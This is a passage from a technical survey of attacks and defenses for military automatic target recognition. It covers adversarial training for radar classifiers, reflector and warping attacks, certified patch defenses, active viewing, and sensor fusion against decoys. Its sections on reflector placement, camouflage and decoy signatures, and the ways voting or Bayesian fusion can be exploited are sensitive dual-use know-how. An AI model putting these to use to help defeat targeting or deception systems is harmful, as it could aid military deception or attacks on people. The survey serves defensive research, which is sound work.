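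Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested robustness only with PGD. The results of Peng and colleagues suggest that a network that resists PGD may have almost no protection against reflectors, so the compressed networks could still be easy to fool in the field. The compression method doesn't depend on PGD, so developers could probably use it on a scatterer-trained network. Results also depend on the data. On a ship dataset with only 500 training images, the best network had a clean accuracy of 54.5% before compression.

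### Learning from simulated radar images

Simulation can supply training images of vehicles that nobody has been able to record. Camus and colleagues used MOCEM, a radar simulator that their company developed for the French defence ministry, to produce images of all ten MSTAR types. To keep the test realistic, they took 3D models from the internet and left in their errors, such as a truck that was 40 centimetres too long and some turrets that pointed the wrong way. They trained only on simulated images and tested on MSTAR's real ones.

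An earlier team had reached 91% with this approach, but its simulations copied the exact vehicles in the test images, including details taken from photographs and notes. With the MOCEM images, the same approach reached 20%. Adversarial training did best of the earlier techniques on the MOCEM images, reaching 27%, or 54% when the researchers also shifted each vehicle randomly within the image.

They then combined adversarial training with domain randomization, which varies the simulated conditions at random so that the network can't depend on any one setting. In each training round they changed the radar's resolution, the background, the sensor noise and the vehicle's position, and deleted half of the vehicle's brightest points. Domain randomization without adversarial training reached 50.5% on real images. Adding adversarial training raised this to 66.7%, and a larger network and averaging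 raised it to 75.3%.

Adversarial training probably helped because the fine detail in simulated images is wrong, and a network that resists small changes relies on it less. The test contained no attacks, so it shows better transfer from simulation to reality and says nothing about deception. (An enemy can use the same kind of simulation to train a substitute model for transfer attacks.)

Accuracy also varied widely between vehicle types. The final system recognised 96% of the 2S1 artillery vehicles but only 48% of the BRDM-2 scout cars. It outperformed the network trained on real images of a different individual vehicle by 5.6 points on the T-72 and 12.5 points on the BMP-2. That comparison favours the simulated data, because the network trained on real images had none of the other improvements.

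### Warped images and readable backgrounds

Adversarial training with PGD covers changes in brightness. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) instead warps the image slightly by moving the nine points of a three-by-three grid. It limits the central point, where the vehicle is, more tightly than the background points. Like rotation, warping can change individual pixels by far more than a PGD budget allows.

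The warping attack succeeded 81.7% of the time against an ordinary network, and PGD succeeded 79.1% of the time. Adversarial training on PGD examples cut PGD's success rate to 48.3%, but warping's only to 63.0%. Two simpler defenses, adding random noise and compressing the image, left warping successful in nearly 80% of attempts.

The researchers allowed larger perturbations to the background because they think SAR networks rely on it too much. They call this "negative robustness", meaning that a network seems robust because it recognises the surroundings, which an attack on the vehicle leaves unchanged. Networks can easily learn to do this from MSTAR, since each vehicle type stands on the same patch of ground in training and test images. A network that identified a T-72 by the ground around it would be of little use once the tank moved elsewhere.

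The evidence for this in the warping study is thin, mainly a heat map in which the network's attention falls more on the background than on the vehicle. The attack also became stronger when the researchers loosened the limit on the vehicle. An experiment by Peng and colleagues suggests the opposite, since a single scatterer fooled networks 45.6% of the time when the search began on the vehicle or its shadow, but only 20.9% when it began in the background. Networks may use both the vehicle and the background, in proportions that vary with the design. A direct test would place the same vehicles on new ground. Camus and colleagues took a similar precaution by randomising the background in training, and their full set of random changes added 7 points even when the fixed background closely matched MSTAR's.

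### Reflectors that work from many directions

Scatterer training prepares a network for scatterers that the attacker chooses separately for each image. SAIPAS, the simulated attack that does not require the radar's viewing angle, uses one fixed arrangement of reflectors. Lemeire and colleagues search for reflector positions that raise the network's average loss over many angles. Each reflector returns a strong echo over about a quarter of a circle, so four reflectors facing different ways can cover every direction. The simulation models fifteen possible paths of a pulse between the three plates of each reflector, then processes the result as a real radar would.

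SAIPAS fooled AConvNet 69.1% of the time. The three scatterers of Peng and colleagues had fooled the same type of network 91.9% of the time, but with a known viewing angle and scatterers chosen separately for each image. Although the two simulations differ, the comparison suggests that uncertainty about the radar's path weakens the attack but leaves it dangerous. The attacker in SAIPAS also needs the radar's technical specifications and enough time to place the reflectors.

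Fixed arrangements of this kind would be useful in the training mix because they are closer to what soldiers could set up. They would have to include bright reflectors, which the 2022 scatterer training left out.

All these studies tested attacks only in software, on MSTAR images that a real radar took of real vehicles. Peng and colleagues left field trials to future work. The warping study describes a physical version of the attack as challenging but suggests that false radio signals might one day produce it. Wickramasinghe and colleagues implemented their networks on physical chips but did not fly them with a radar, and the energy figures for the FPGAs come from the manufacturer's design software.

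### What the defense costs a force

Scatterer training lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points, adding seven errors per thousand vehicles. Against three scatterers, it corrected 382 errors per thousand. The defense therefore reduces total errors if the enemy equips more than about 1.8% of vehicles with such reflectors (0.7 / (0.7 + 38.2) = 0.018). The threshold would be higher if the training lowered clean accuracy by more outside MSTAR's conditions.

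Peng and colleagues report that attacked images of a bulldozer are usually misclassified as a truck, an air-defence gun or a T-62 tank, regardless of the attack or network. Some errors are more serious than others, because a commander might waste a weapon on the bulldozer, or overlook a real gun if it were misclassified as a bulldozer.

The tests can't measure false alarms because every image contains a known vehicle and the network must choose a label from its list. It would give one of those labels even to a civilian truck or a pile of scrap metal. A full system also has a detector, which these studies did not train. Adversarial training could increase or reduce a detector's false alarms, and a force would need to find out which before using it.

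**Onboard computing.** Techniques that researchers combine with adversarial training can require more computing on board. Camus and colleagues got their best result by averaging ten networks over 20 shifted copies of each image, which takes 200 network runs per image and adds only two points of accuracy.

**Retraining time.** A force has to retrain when the enemy fields a new vehicle or adds equipment that changes its radar echo. Camus and colleagues kept the computation for training low by using a single-step attack instead of the 50-step attack in the earlier recipe, and found that it also worked better. Simulating the training images for ten vehicles took two weeks on two standard personal computers, an average of less than a day and a half per vehicle. To add a new vehicle this way, the force needs a 3D model of it.

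## Defenses against adversarial patches and camouflage

Adversarial training on faint image changes does little against patches, so engineers have tried covering parts of the image, finding and erasing the patch, and moving the camera to look again.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, describe a patch defense that was reported to have the best practical results on ImageNet until other researchers attacked it and cut its accuracy to 14%. Levine and Feizi instead propose a certified defense, with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. The limit is on the patch's size, so the attacker may put any pattern anywhere in the image as long as it fits inside one square of a given width.

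### Voting on narrow strips

In Levine and Feizi's method, column smoothing, a network classifies an image from one narrow vertical strip at a time, with the rest blanked out. The method uses a strip starting at every column, wrapping around at the edge, and chooses the label predicted for the most strips. The network trains on such strips, so it learns to recognise an object from a small part of it.

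A patch can influence only the strips that it touches. If the patch is m pixels wide and the strips are b pixels wide, a strip touches the patch when it starts on any of the patch's m columns or on any of the b − 1 columns to its left. That makes m + b − 1 strips. In the worst case, every one of them switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up. Each switch costs the leader one vote and gives its rival one, so the lead shrinks by two. The result is therefore certified if

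lead > 2 × (m + b − 1).

An image 224 pixels wide has 224 strips. If each strip is 19 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide, which covers about 2% of a square image, touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. The result is therefore guaranteed only if the winning class leads by more than 100 votes. Suppose 150 strips vote "tank" and 40 vote "truck". The attacker can at worst turn this into 100 against 90, and "tank" still wins. If the vote is 140 to 50, the attacker might turn it into 90 against 100, so there is no guarantee.

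The defender doesn't need to know where the patch is, or whether there is one. The calculation also works on an image that already contains a patch, because the clean and attacked versions differ only inside that square. A system in the field could therefore report, for each image, whether a patch of the assumed size could have changed the answer, but not whether the answer was right.

Levine and Feizi also tried small square blocks in place of strips. With the sizes above, a patch touches 5% of the possible blocks, compared with 22% of the possible strips. Strips still gave better guarantees because the network recognised objects more accurately from a strip than from a block.

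Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system labels correctly and with a guarantee. Levine and Feizi reached 13.9% on ImageNet against a 42-pixel patch, with a clean accuracy of 44.6%. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) kept the voting rule but switched to a vision transformer, which divides an image into small tiles and can skip the blank ones, so it copes better with an image that is mostly missing. Against a 32-pixel patch, certified accuracy rose from 18.3% with an older type of network to 31.6% with a transformer of similar size, and to 38.3% with a larger one.

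The larger transformer's clean accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 81.8% for an ordinary version. Widening the strips to 37 pixels raised clean accuracy to 73.2% and left certified accuracy almost unchanged at 38.2%, even though the required lead grew to 136 votes. The wider strips probably made the votes more accurate, offsetting the larger required lead.

The method is slow because the network must run once per strip. For 1,024 images, the older network took 149.5 seconds with column smoothing and 0.67 seconds without it. The larger transformer took 31.5 seconds with smoothing. When Salman and colleagues used only every tenth strip, the transformer took 3.2 seconds, about three times as long as without the defense, and certified accuracy fell slightly to 36.9%.

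### Covering the patch with masks

Column smoothing loses accuracy because the network never sees the whole object. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, do the reverse and hide a small part of the image while showing the rest. Their defense works with any ordinary classifier. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, their formula gives 36 overlapping square masks, each 64 pixels wide, placed so that at least one of them must cover the whole patch. The program then works in two rounds:

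1. Apply each mask in turn and classify each of the 36 masked images.
2. If all the answers agree, output that label.
3. If they don't, take each answer that differs from the majority, keep its mask in place and add every mask in the set as a second cover. If all the answers with two masks agree, output that label.
4. If no minority answer passes this check, output the majority label.

The proof requires only that the classifier would label the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. Suppose an enemy puts a patch on a tank to make the classifier label it "truck". One first-round mask hides the patch completely, and the classifier labels that image "tank", so the 36 labels can't all be "truck". A minority label of "truck" fails the check because one of the second masks hides the patch and produces a "tank" label that breaks the agreement. The minority label "tank" from the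 mask that hides the patch always passes, since no attacked pixels remain in view. So the program never reaches step 4 with "truck" as the majority.

To measure certified accuracy, the researchers test this condition on labelled images, using 666 mask combinations per image. Against a patch covering 2% of the image, the defense reached 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, less than one percentage point below that of the undefended classifier.

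Unlike the vote count in column smoothing, this condition depends on the clean image and its true label. A system in the field has neither, so it can't check whether the proof covers a given image. The 62.1% is an estimate of how the defense will perform on similar images, not a guarantee for any particular one.

PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%. Video at 30 frames a second allows 33 milliseconds per frame, so Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some frames or running the masked images in parallel on several processors. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to the network's intermediate results, so the early layers run only once. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the two rounds of masking to images with several labels, and still describes PatchCleanser as the state of the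 art for single-label images.

An easier goal is to raise an alarm when the model's answers on masked images disagree, without recovering the correct label. An earlier defense of this kind, Minority Reports, reached a certified accuracy of up to 74.3% against the same patch size. But an enemy can trigger the alarm on purpose and leave the system without an answer.

### When the patch is larger than assumed

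PatchCleanser's proof doesn't hold if the real patch is larger than the assumed one, although the classifier may still answer correctly. In the example, the first mask covers pixel columns 0 to 63 and the next covers 33 to 96. A 32-pixel patch always fits under one of the masks, but a 33-pixel patch on columns 32 to 64 sticks out by one column whichever mask the program uses.

A defender can assume a larger patch than he expects. When Xiang and colleagues set the assumed area to four times the real one, clean accuracy barely changed but certified accuracy fell. Certified accuracy was 46.1% against a patch 64 pixels wide and 20.5% against one 112 pixels wide, half the width of the image.

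Column smoothing isn't designed for a particular patch size, so a larger patch only raises the vote margin the winning class needs for certification. With 19-pixel strips, even a unanimous vote can't certify a prediction against a patch wider than 93 pixels. PatchGuard, an older masking method, is more brittle because, as Salman and colleagues point out, each version has a certified accuracy of zero against any patch larger than the one it was built for.

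The shape and number of patches matter as much as their size, and an enemy who can attach one patch to a vehicle can usually attach two. On 500 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% when the attacker could use any rectangle of that area, including a long thin strip. It was 63.2% against a single 2% square and 45.8% against two separate 1% squares. Column smoothing is also weaker against two patches. Two 23-pixel patches have about the same total area as one 32-pixel patch, but they can touch 82 strips, which raises the required lead from 100 votes to 164.

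### Finding objects that a patch hides

A hiding attack, which uses a patch to make a detector miss an object, is harder to defend against than an attack that makes a classifier give the wrong label. A classifier gives one label per image, so different labels for copies of the image with different areas masked suggest an attack. A detector can return any number of objects, and a mask that covers the patch may also hide a small vehicle beside it. The defense therefore has to accept objects that appear in only some of the masked copies, which risks false alarms.

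A detector's certified recall is the share of real objects that it is proven to find despite any patch within stated limits. DetectorGuard, the first certified defense against hiding attacks, achieved a certified recall of about 30% on VOC and 10% on COCO, two collections of everyday photographs. Those figures assume a single patch covering 1% of the image and placed far from the object.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it hides one side and runs the detector on the other, then swaps the sides. A reasonably small patch misses at least one line, so at least one of these masked images hides it completely. ObjectSeeker discards boxes that repeat what the detector found in the full image, merges any others and adds them to the output.

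ObjectSeeker's certified recall was roughly two to six times DetectorGuard's, a gain of about 10 to 40 percentage points, and performance on clean images fell by about 1%. The tests used VOC, COCO and KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed from a car. The figures date from 2022, and none comes from aerial imagery.

The defense can run without information about the patch's size, but the proof depends on it. Xiang and colleagues note that nobody can certify a system against an attacker with unlimited means. The proof also guarantees less than an ordinary detection test requires. An object counts as found if a box with the right label covers enough of it, even if the box surrounds only the rear half of a tank. That may be enough to alert an operator but too little to aim a weapon. The proof covers only attacks that hide objects, not patches that make the detector report a vehicle that isn't there.

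A patch on the object itself is harder to handle than one nearby. For example, a vehicle might be 100 pixels long, with a 20-pixel-wide patch spanning its full height. If the patch is at one end, dividing the image beside it leaves up to 80 pixels of the vehicle for the detector, but if the patch is in the middle, no half-image without it shows more than 40.

Aerial images make this worse because the objects are small. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a square patch covering 1% of the area is 100 pixels wide, while a vehicle seen from high altitude may be only 40 pixels long. A limit that seems strict for a photograph of a motorcycle would let the attacker cover the whole vehicle in an aerial image, so certified recall is likely to be lower there for the same patch percentage.

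### Locating and erasing patches

Other defenses try to remove the patch but offer no proof of robustness. Segment and Complete (SAC) and PatchZero train a second network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch, then blank them out. Local gradients smoothing (LGS) dampens areas where neighbouring pixels change abruptly, as they do in the noisy patterns that many attacks produce, and needs no second network.

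Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, compared these methods on 41 vehicle models in CARLA, a driving simulator. They put a pattern on the side of each vehicle that covered a quarter of the vehicle's bounding box in the first view. The EoT attack produces noisy patterns that work from many angles, and the AdvCaT attack produces a mosaic that looks like ordinary camouflage. The scores are average precision, the measure that is averaged to give mAP.

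| Defense | No attack | Noisy pattern | Camouflage-like pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| SAC | 79.3% | 31.7% | 39.1% |
| PatchZero | 80.9% | 76.1% | 40.5% |
| LGS | 80.3% | 74.7% | 51.3% |
| Moving the camera | 83.2% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

PatchZero undid most of the damage from the noisy pattern but almost none of the damage from the camouflage. SAC barely helped against either, because its completion step, which fills out the shape of the suspected patch, blanked out too much of the vehicle.

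The versions of SAC and PatchZero in the table were trained on noisy patches, so they were poorly prepared to detect camouflage patterns. Training them on camouflage would probably help, but an enemy could then choose another pattern. Yang and colleagues also ran the competing defenses themselves and may not have used the best settings for each.

An attacker who knows about the eraser can also design the pattern to get past it. In a separate test on scanned 3D objects, 4% to 9% of attacks that targeted only the classifier succeeded against PatchZero, compared with 81% of attacks that targeted both the classifier and the eraser. Success rates also rose from 10–11% to 57% against SAC, and from 5–7% to 60% against adversarial training on patch-shaped attacks.

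### Moving to look again

A pattern that fools a camera from one angle may not fool it from another. In active viewing, one network combines the camera's views so far into a running judgment, and a second network chooses its next view.

In *Embodied Active Defense*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) built the first active-viewing defense against patches and tested it in simulation. For face recognition, the system took up to four looks at a face. Adaptive attacks succeeded every time without a defense. Against active viewing, they hid a person's identity in 22.1% of attempts and impersonated someone else in 8.3%. The PatchZero defense stopped only about one attack in ten. Each rate comes from 100 pairs of faces.

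The researchers also tested how much each part of the system contributed. Moving the camera at random and combining the views cut the success of simple impersonation attacks to between 4% and 8%, but an attack designed to work across 15 degrees in either direction still succeeded 77% of the time. Adding the network that learns to combine views reduced this to 31%, choosing the camera movements well reduced it to 11%, and training with random patches reduced it to 7%. Most of the protection against the stronger attack therefore came from learning to combine the views.

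Results on vehicles were weaker. Wu and colleagues placed patches on billboards in 360 simulated street scenes, which lowered a detector's mAP from 46.6% to between 30.6% and 34.2%. Active viewing raised mAP to about 39.4%, recovering roughly half of the loss.

The 2025 system learned its camera movements by trial and error and took up to 16 looks at a face. In the face tests, the researchers restricted the camera's angles so that it couldn't turn until the patch was out of sight. Adaptive attacks meant to hide a person's identity succeeded at most 14% of the time, compared with 22% against the 2024 system. In the vehicle tests in the table, active viewing scored almost the same with and without an attack, and the camouflage made no difference.

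Those vehicle scores are probably too optimistic, because Yang and colleagues designed the patterns to fool the detector, not the system that moves the camera. In their tests on the scanned objects, an adaptive attack succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% for other attacks. That is still about half the success rate against the best eraser they trained on attacks.

Both experiments took place entirely in simulation, where a system can take another look without penalty. A drone circling a vehicle could use the same method, but each extra look would take time and expose it to enemy fire. A missile in its final seconds has little room to change its viewing angle, and a satellite may have to wait for its next pass.

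### Camouflage that covers the whole object

Certificates for patches assume that some of the object's pixels remain untouched. ObjectSeeker excludes patches that cover the entire object, on the grounds that neither a person nor a machine can detect something completely invisible. This makes sense for a sheet that blocks the view, but a person may well spot a painted tank by its gun barrel, its shadow or the tracks behind it.

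The proof can't use those clues if they lie inside the altered area, which covers the whole tank when the tank is painted all over. It assumes the attacker can set every pixel in that area to any value, including a perfect picture of empty ground, although no paint could achieve that from every angle.

In column smoothing, a tank 120 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image touches 138 strips, so a guarantee would require a lead of 276 votes when there are only 224. Masking fails too, because a mask large enough to hide all the paint also hides the tank, and a classifier that still labelled the image "tank" would be recognising the surrounding ground. A guarantee against camouflage would need a different kind of limit on the attacker, perhaps based on the colours paint can produce or the need for one pattern to work from every direction. None of the certified defenses described here uses such a limit.

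Armies already paint whole vehicles and drape them in netting, so the guarantee doesn't cover the camouflage they ordinarily use. Active viewing doesn't depend on untouched pixels and might do better, but the 2025 vehicle test doesn't establish this. Its camouflage pattern covered only a quarter of the box around each vehicle, so the camera could move and find a side without any pattern.

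## Combining sensors to expose decoys

Paint can hide a tank from a camera, but it does little to change the engine's heat or the hull's radar echo. An inflatable decoy can look like a tank in a photograph, but it has no hot engine, and its fabric lets most radar waves through. Engineers exploit both weaknesses with sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one judgment. The enemy then has to match several signatures at once, though some decoy makers claim to manage two or three.

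### What a decoy has to reproduce

| Sensor | What it records | What a decoy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera | Shape, colour, texture, shadow | The right outline, with enough detail for the viewing distance |
| Infrared camera | Heat radiation from surfaces | Warm parts in the right places |
| Radar | Strength and layout of echoes | Metal or reflectors that return a similar echo |
| Radio receiver | Signals from radars, radios and jammers | A transmitter that sends similar signals |
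| Video or repeated images | Movement, crew activity, tracks | A way to move, and people who tend it |
| Microphone | Engine and gun noise | A similar engine, or a loudspeaker |

A vehicle's heat signature varies more than its shape. An infrared image depends on a surface's temperature and on its emissivity, which measures how well the surface emits heat radiation compared with a perfect emitter. Bare metal has an emissivity of only about 0.05 to 0.3 (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*), so it mostly reflects the heat of its surroundings. A tank's infrared image also changes after a long drive, in the rain or at dawn. This variation helps decoy makers, who only need to produce an image that a real tank might plausibly have.

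How hard a radar is to deceive depends on what it measures. A basic air-defense radar shows an aircraft as a moving point, which a small drone with a reflector can imitate. More capable radars also measure an object's length and detect the flicker that spinning engine blades add to the echo. The American MALD, a small decoy missile, imitates these features electronically. Its design is secret, so BGR's *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars* uses a Boeing patent to explain it. The decoy splits and delays each radar pulse before returning it, which makes the decoy seem longer. It also adds the flicker of a jet engine and varies the returned signal so that the apparent centre of the reflection shifts, as it does on a large aircraft.

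Finabel (2025), a cooperation body of European armies, says a decoy should match the visual, thermal, electromagnetic and radar signatures of the original. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) cites a French defense journal that adds sound and a mechanism that simulates an explosion and fire after a hit.

### Recent decoys and what gave them away

The silhouettes that Russia paints on its airfields reproduce only the shape of an aircraft. Justin Bronk, an airpower analyst, suggests in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields* (2024) that they may divert attack drones that use a simple camera to find aircraft shapes. British military intelligence noticed that helicopters had landed on top of painted fighters at an airfield in occupied Crimea, according to Euromaidan Press' *Helicopters landing on painted fighter silhouettes expose flaws in Russia’s decoy strategy*.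 The painted shapes might have passed for real aircraft in a single photograph, but a series of photographs would have exposed them.

Ukrainian copies of the M777 howitzer imitate some of its heat. They consist mainly of plywood and pipes, and cost under $1,000 according to a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent, or about £800 according to the NZ Herald. The BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns* gives $500 to $600 for a volunteer group's version. Plywood doesn't give off the right heat, so the steel company Metinvest includes some metal in its copies. Its workers also found that smoke bombs in the barrel can imitate the heat of firing, The Jerusalem Post reports. Soldiers told a volunteer who built decoy missile launchers that the main problem with the decoys was that they didn't shoot.

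Decoys of the HIMARS rocket launcher have improved as the enemy has looked harder. Early copies were wooden frames on pickup trucks, while the latest are metal and contain sources of heat and radar signals. One company built a copy on a modified truck, and an anonymous source from the project told Ukrainska Pravda that only the sound of the gears gave it away when it moved. That claim is probably exaggerated, since the source helped make the copy.

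Inflatable decoys can also imitate several of a vehicle's signatures. According to Fiorenza (2023), the Czech company Inflatech gives its 44-kilogram Leopard 2 decoy an "optical granularity" of 0.2 metres, a thermal one of 0.6 metres and an electronic one of 4 metres. These figures are presumably the sizes of the smallest details the decoy reproduces. If so, the decoy might pass for a real tank on a coarse surveillance radar, but a radar image with one-foot resolution, like those in MSTAR, would divide an eight-metre hull into about 26 cells along its length, and the decoy would show only two distinct patches across them. Inflatables of various makes cost from $10,000 to $100,000, according to Business Insider's *Inflatable tanks are being used on battlefields in Ukraine*.

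Russia has also turned to Chinese inflatable decoys. TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* describes advertisements in which some aircraft models cost only a few hundred dollars and some models imitate heat and radio signals, though these may not be the same models. These are sellers' claims, not measurements.

A decoy Patriot air-defense battery also has to behave convincingly. The Modern War Institute's *False targets, real survivability*, by two US Army air-defense officers, describes a strike in which radio signals recorded by a satellite led a Russian drone to an apparent battery. Russian commentators later noticed wooden missiles, the wrong generator and a crew member calmly driving a tow truck to the burning radar. Ukrainian crews stay near such decoys and move the parts around to create a routine. The decoys don't have to transmit much, because real Ukrainian batteries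 strictly limit their transmissions.

By May 2025, Russian officials had claimed that at least five Patriot systems had been destroyed, and they claimed as many as five more later that year, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries. The officers take this as evidence that the decoys work, and it probably is in part, but armies also exaggerate their successes.

A decoy with a convincing outline can still look fake at close range. In January 2026 a Russian drone hit a mock-up F-16 at a Ukrainian airfield, and its camera showed a misshapen air intake and drooping wings. Večernji list's *Neugodno iznenađenje* reports that the Russian unit admitted it had struck a fake.

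The Russian Parodiya drone resembles an armed Shahed attack drone on radar because it contains a Luneburg reflector, a sphere that sends radar waves back towards their source, according to the Kyiv Post. By November 2024, decoys made up more than half of the drones attacking Ukraine, two sources told the Associated Press for *Operation False Target*. Ukraine's air force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said that each drone appeared on radar only as a point with a speed, direction and altitude.

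Six months later Ihnat said that people on the ground had learned to recognise the decoys by their sound, appearance and the way they flew, but that this takes time and experience (NV, *Ukrainian troops identify Shahed and fake drones by sound*, 2025). This is the best public example of one kind of sensor exposing a decoy designed to fool another, though Ihnat gave no error rate. Euromaidan Press' *Missiles can’t stop them all* describes decoys that look and sound like Shaheds and are hard to distinguish at first.

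Identifying a drone's model has also become less useful for spotting decoys. The Gerbera began as a decoy, but Russia now also uses it as an attack drone with an AI seeker, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones hammer Russian supply lines* (2026). The drone's sound may reveal its model but not whether it carries a warhead.

### Adding up the evidence

A defender can combine sensor readings with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. For each sensor, the defender works out a likelihood ratio:

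ratio = probability of this reading from a real target / probability of this reading from a decoy

A ratio above 1 favours a real target, a ratio below 1 favours a decoy, and a ratio of exactly 1 tells the defender nothing. If the sensors' errors are independent, the ratios multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × camera ratio × infrared ratio × radar ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a suspected tank is real before the defender looks at any sensor. Suppose they are even, and the tank matches a real one in visible light and in heat, so both ratios are 1. Its radar echo, however, is unusually weak. If 4% of real tanks and 80% of decoys return an echo that weak, the radar ratio is 0.05. The posterior odds are 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.05, so the chance that the tank is real is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 5%.

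If the enemy then adds a suitable radar reflector, the decoy's echo looks the same as a real tank's. The radar ratio becomes 1, and the chance that the target is real returns to 50%, because the judgment depended entirely on the radar.

The result is worse if the defender doesn't know about the reflectors. By the old figures, 96% of real tanks return a normal echo but only 20% of decoys do, so the defender uses a ratio of 0.96 / 0.20 = 4.8 and believes that the decoy has an 83% chance of being real. With this out-of-date ratio, the defender's estimate is worse than it would have been without radar.

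The enemy can also lower the prior odds that a target is real by building more decoys. With nine perfect decoys for each real tank, each suspected tank has a 10% chance of being real, whatever the sensors record. Whether that justifies firing a missile depends partly on what the missile and the tank cost. Ukrainian crews shoot at drones that are probably decoys because an armed one could do too much damage if it got through.

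Radar silence can also be evidence of a decoy, but the enemy can weaken that evidence by transmitting less from real radars. Suppose a decoy Patriot radar never transmits. If real ones transmit during 90% of a satellite's passes, the likelihood ratio of silence from a real radar versus a decoy is 0.1 / 1 = 0.1, which strongly suggests a decoy. If real ones transmit during only 20% of passes, the ratio is 0.8, and silence barely helps tell them apart. By limiting their radar transmissions, Ukrainian batteries therefore protect their decoys as well as themselves.

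Multiplying the sensors' likelihood ratios is valid only if their errors are independent for both real targets and decoys, and often they aren't. A single heavy net can blur a real tank's outline and cover its warm engine. If the camera and infrared readings each have a ratio of 0.2, multiplying them gives 0.04, or a 4% chance that the tank is real, starting from even odds. But if the net caused both readings, the infrared camera may have added nothing new, and the correct ratio would be nearer 0.2, which gives a 17% chance.

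### Voting rules and how to beat them

Many systems count votes instead of combining probabilities. Suppose each of three sensors recognises 90% of real targets and wrongly accepts 20% of decoys, with independent errors. The last two columns show what happens when the enemy completely hides the real target from one sensor, or builds a decoy that always fools one sensor.

| Rule for accepting a target | Real targets missed | Decoys accepted | Real targets missed, one sensor suppressed | Decoys accepted, one sensor fooled |
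|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 27.1% | 0.8% | 100% | 4% |
| Any one is enough | 0.1% | 48.8% | 1% | 100% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 10.4% | 19% | 36% |

If all three sensors must agree, the enemy can hide real vehicles from the sensor that is easiest to defeat, for example by insulating the engine or jamming the radar, even if the other two work perfectly. If any one sensor is enough, the enemy can fill the target list with cheap decoys that imitate a single signature, such as painted aircraft.

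The majority rule is the hardest to exploit with one trick, but a decoy that matches a real target in two signatures always passes as real. The decoy tank in the example above has the right shape and heat, so it passes by two votes to one, even though it has only a 5% chance of being real. The vote ignores how strong the radar's evidence is. Weighing that evidence avoids this mistake, but gives the enemy a reason to cover real tanks with radar-absorbing material so that the defender dismisses them as decoys.

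A rule that flags only disagreement between sensors has a similar weakness, because a disguise like that of Reifschneider's boats registers on both sensors.

### Measured gains and missing tests

Wang and colleagues tested a form of majority voting on camouflaged model vehicles seen from a drone. The drone carried a thermal camera, a multispectral camera, which splits light into 25 narrow bands, and a polarization camera, which records the direction in which light waves vibrate. Materials and surfaces affect polarization differently, which can help separate metal from plastic. There were five kinds of scale model: tanks and missile vehicles in both metal and plastic, with the plastic ones standing in for decoys, and a jeep.

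The team collected 3,726 synchronized sets of images over woodland, grass, bare ground and built-up areas, and used four-fifths for training. The vehicles were only about 26 to 39 pixels across in images of 2,448 by 2,048 pixels. A separate detector searched each camera's images. The program accepted an object if at least two detectors found it in the same place and gave it the same label, or if only one detector found it but with confidence above 75%.

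| Method | mAP | Share of vehicles found | Share of detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal only | 73.1% | 52.2% | 87.3% |
| Multispectral only | 75.7% | 58.6% | 92.3% |
| Polarization only | 77.2% | 61.6% | 91.7% |
| Voting | 82.7% | 70.4% | 89.9% |

Voting found more vehicles than any single camera, but it still missed three in ten, and its detections were no more likely to be correct. The size of the gain is uncertain because polarization alone scored 73.8% mAP in a second comparison in the paper. Networks that fused the cameras' data internally scored between 73.4% and 78.3%.

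The benefit of requiring agreement is clearest in comparison with pooling all the detections and removing only overlapping duplicates, which is close to accepting a detection from any one sensor. Per 1,000 vehicles, voting would produce roughly 700 correct detections and 80 false ones. One pooled version would find about as many vehicles but produce roughly 1,050 false detections. The gap is probably so large because the detectors reported anything with a confidence above 10%. A stricter threshold would have removed many false alarms but missed more vehicles.

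These results are encouraging for finding camouflaged vehicles, but they're weak evidence on decoys. The scores average all five kinds of vehicle, so they don't show how often the system mistook plastic for metal. The paper doesn't mention anyone heating the plastic models or otherwise adapting them to defeat the cameras. A scale model also lacks the heat of a full-sized tank with its engine running. In one case the thermal camera missed a metal tank because metal gives off little heat radiation.

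The same voting method did less convincingly on a public collection of indoor images of people from colour, depth and thermal cameras. It beat the best earlier score on the usual measure, 58.8% against 53.1%, but scored only 29.0% on a stricter measure that rewards accurately drawn boxes, far below the earlier methods. (The comparison is doubtful, since the earlier methods score higher on the stricter measure than on the easier one, which shouldn't be possible.)

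Public data for better tests is scarce. A widely used American collection of paired visible and infrared images of military vehicles dates from 2006, according to *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024). *FDCT* (2025), which classifies vehicles by combining sensors, lists ten vehicle types in that collection, including a T-72 tank and two civilian vehicles, but no decoys. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a web search for images of vehicles under multispectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. The search found only 69, covering four types, and most were close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle was easy to see.

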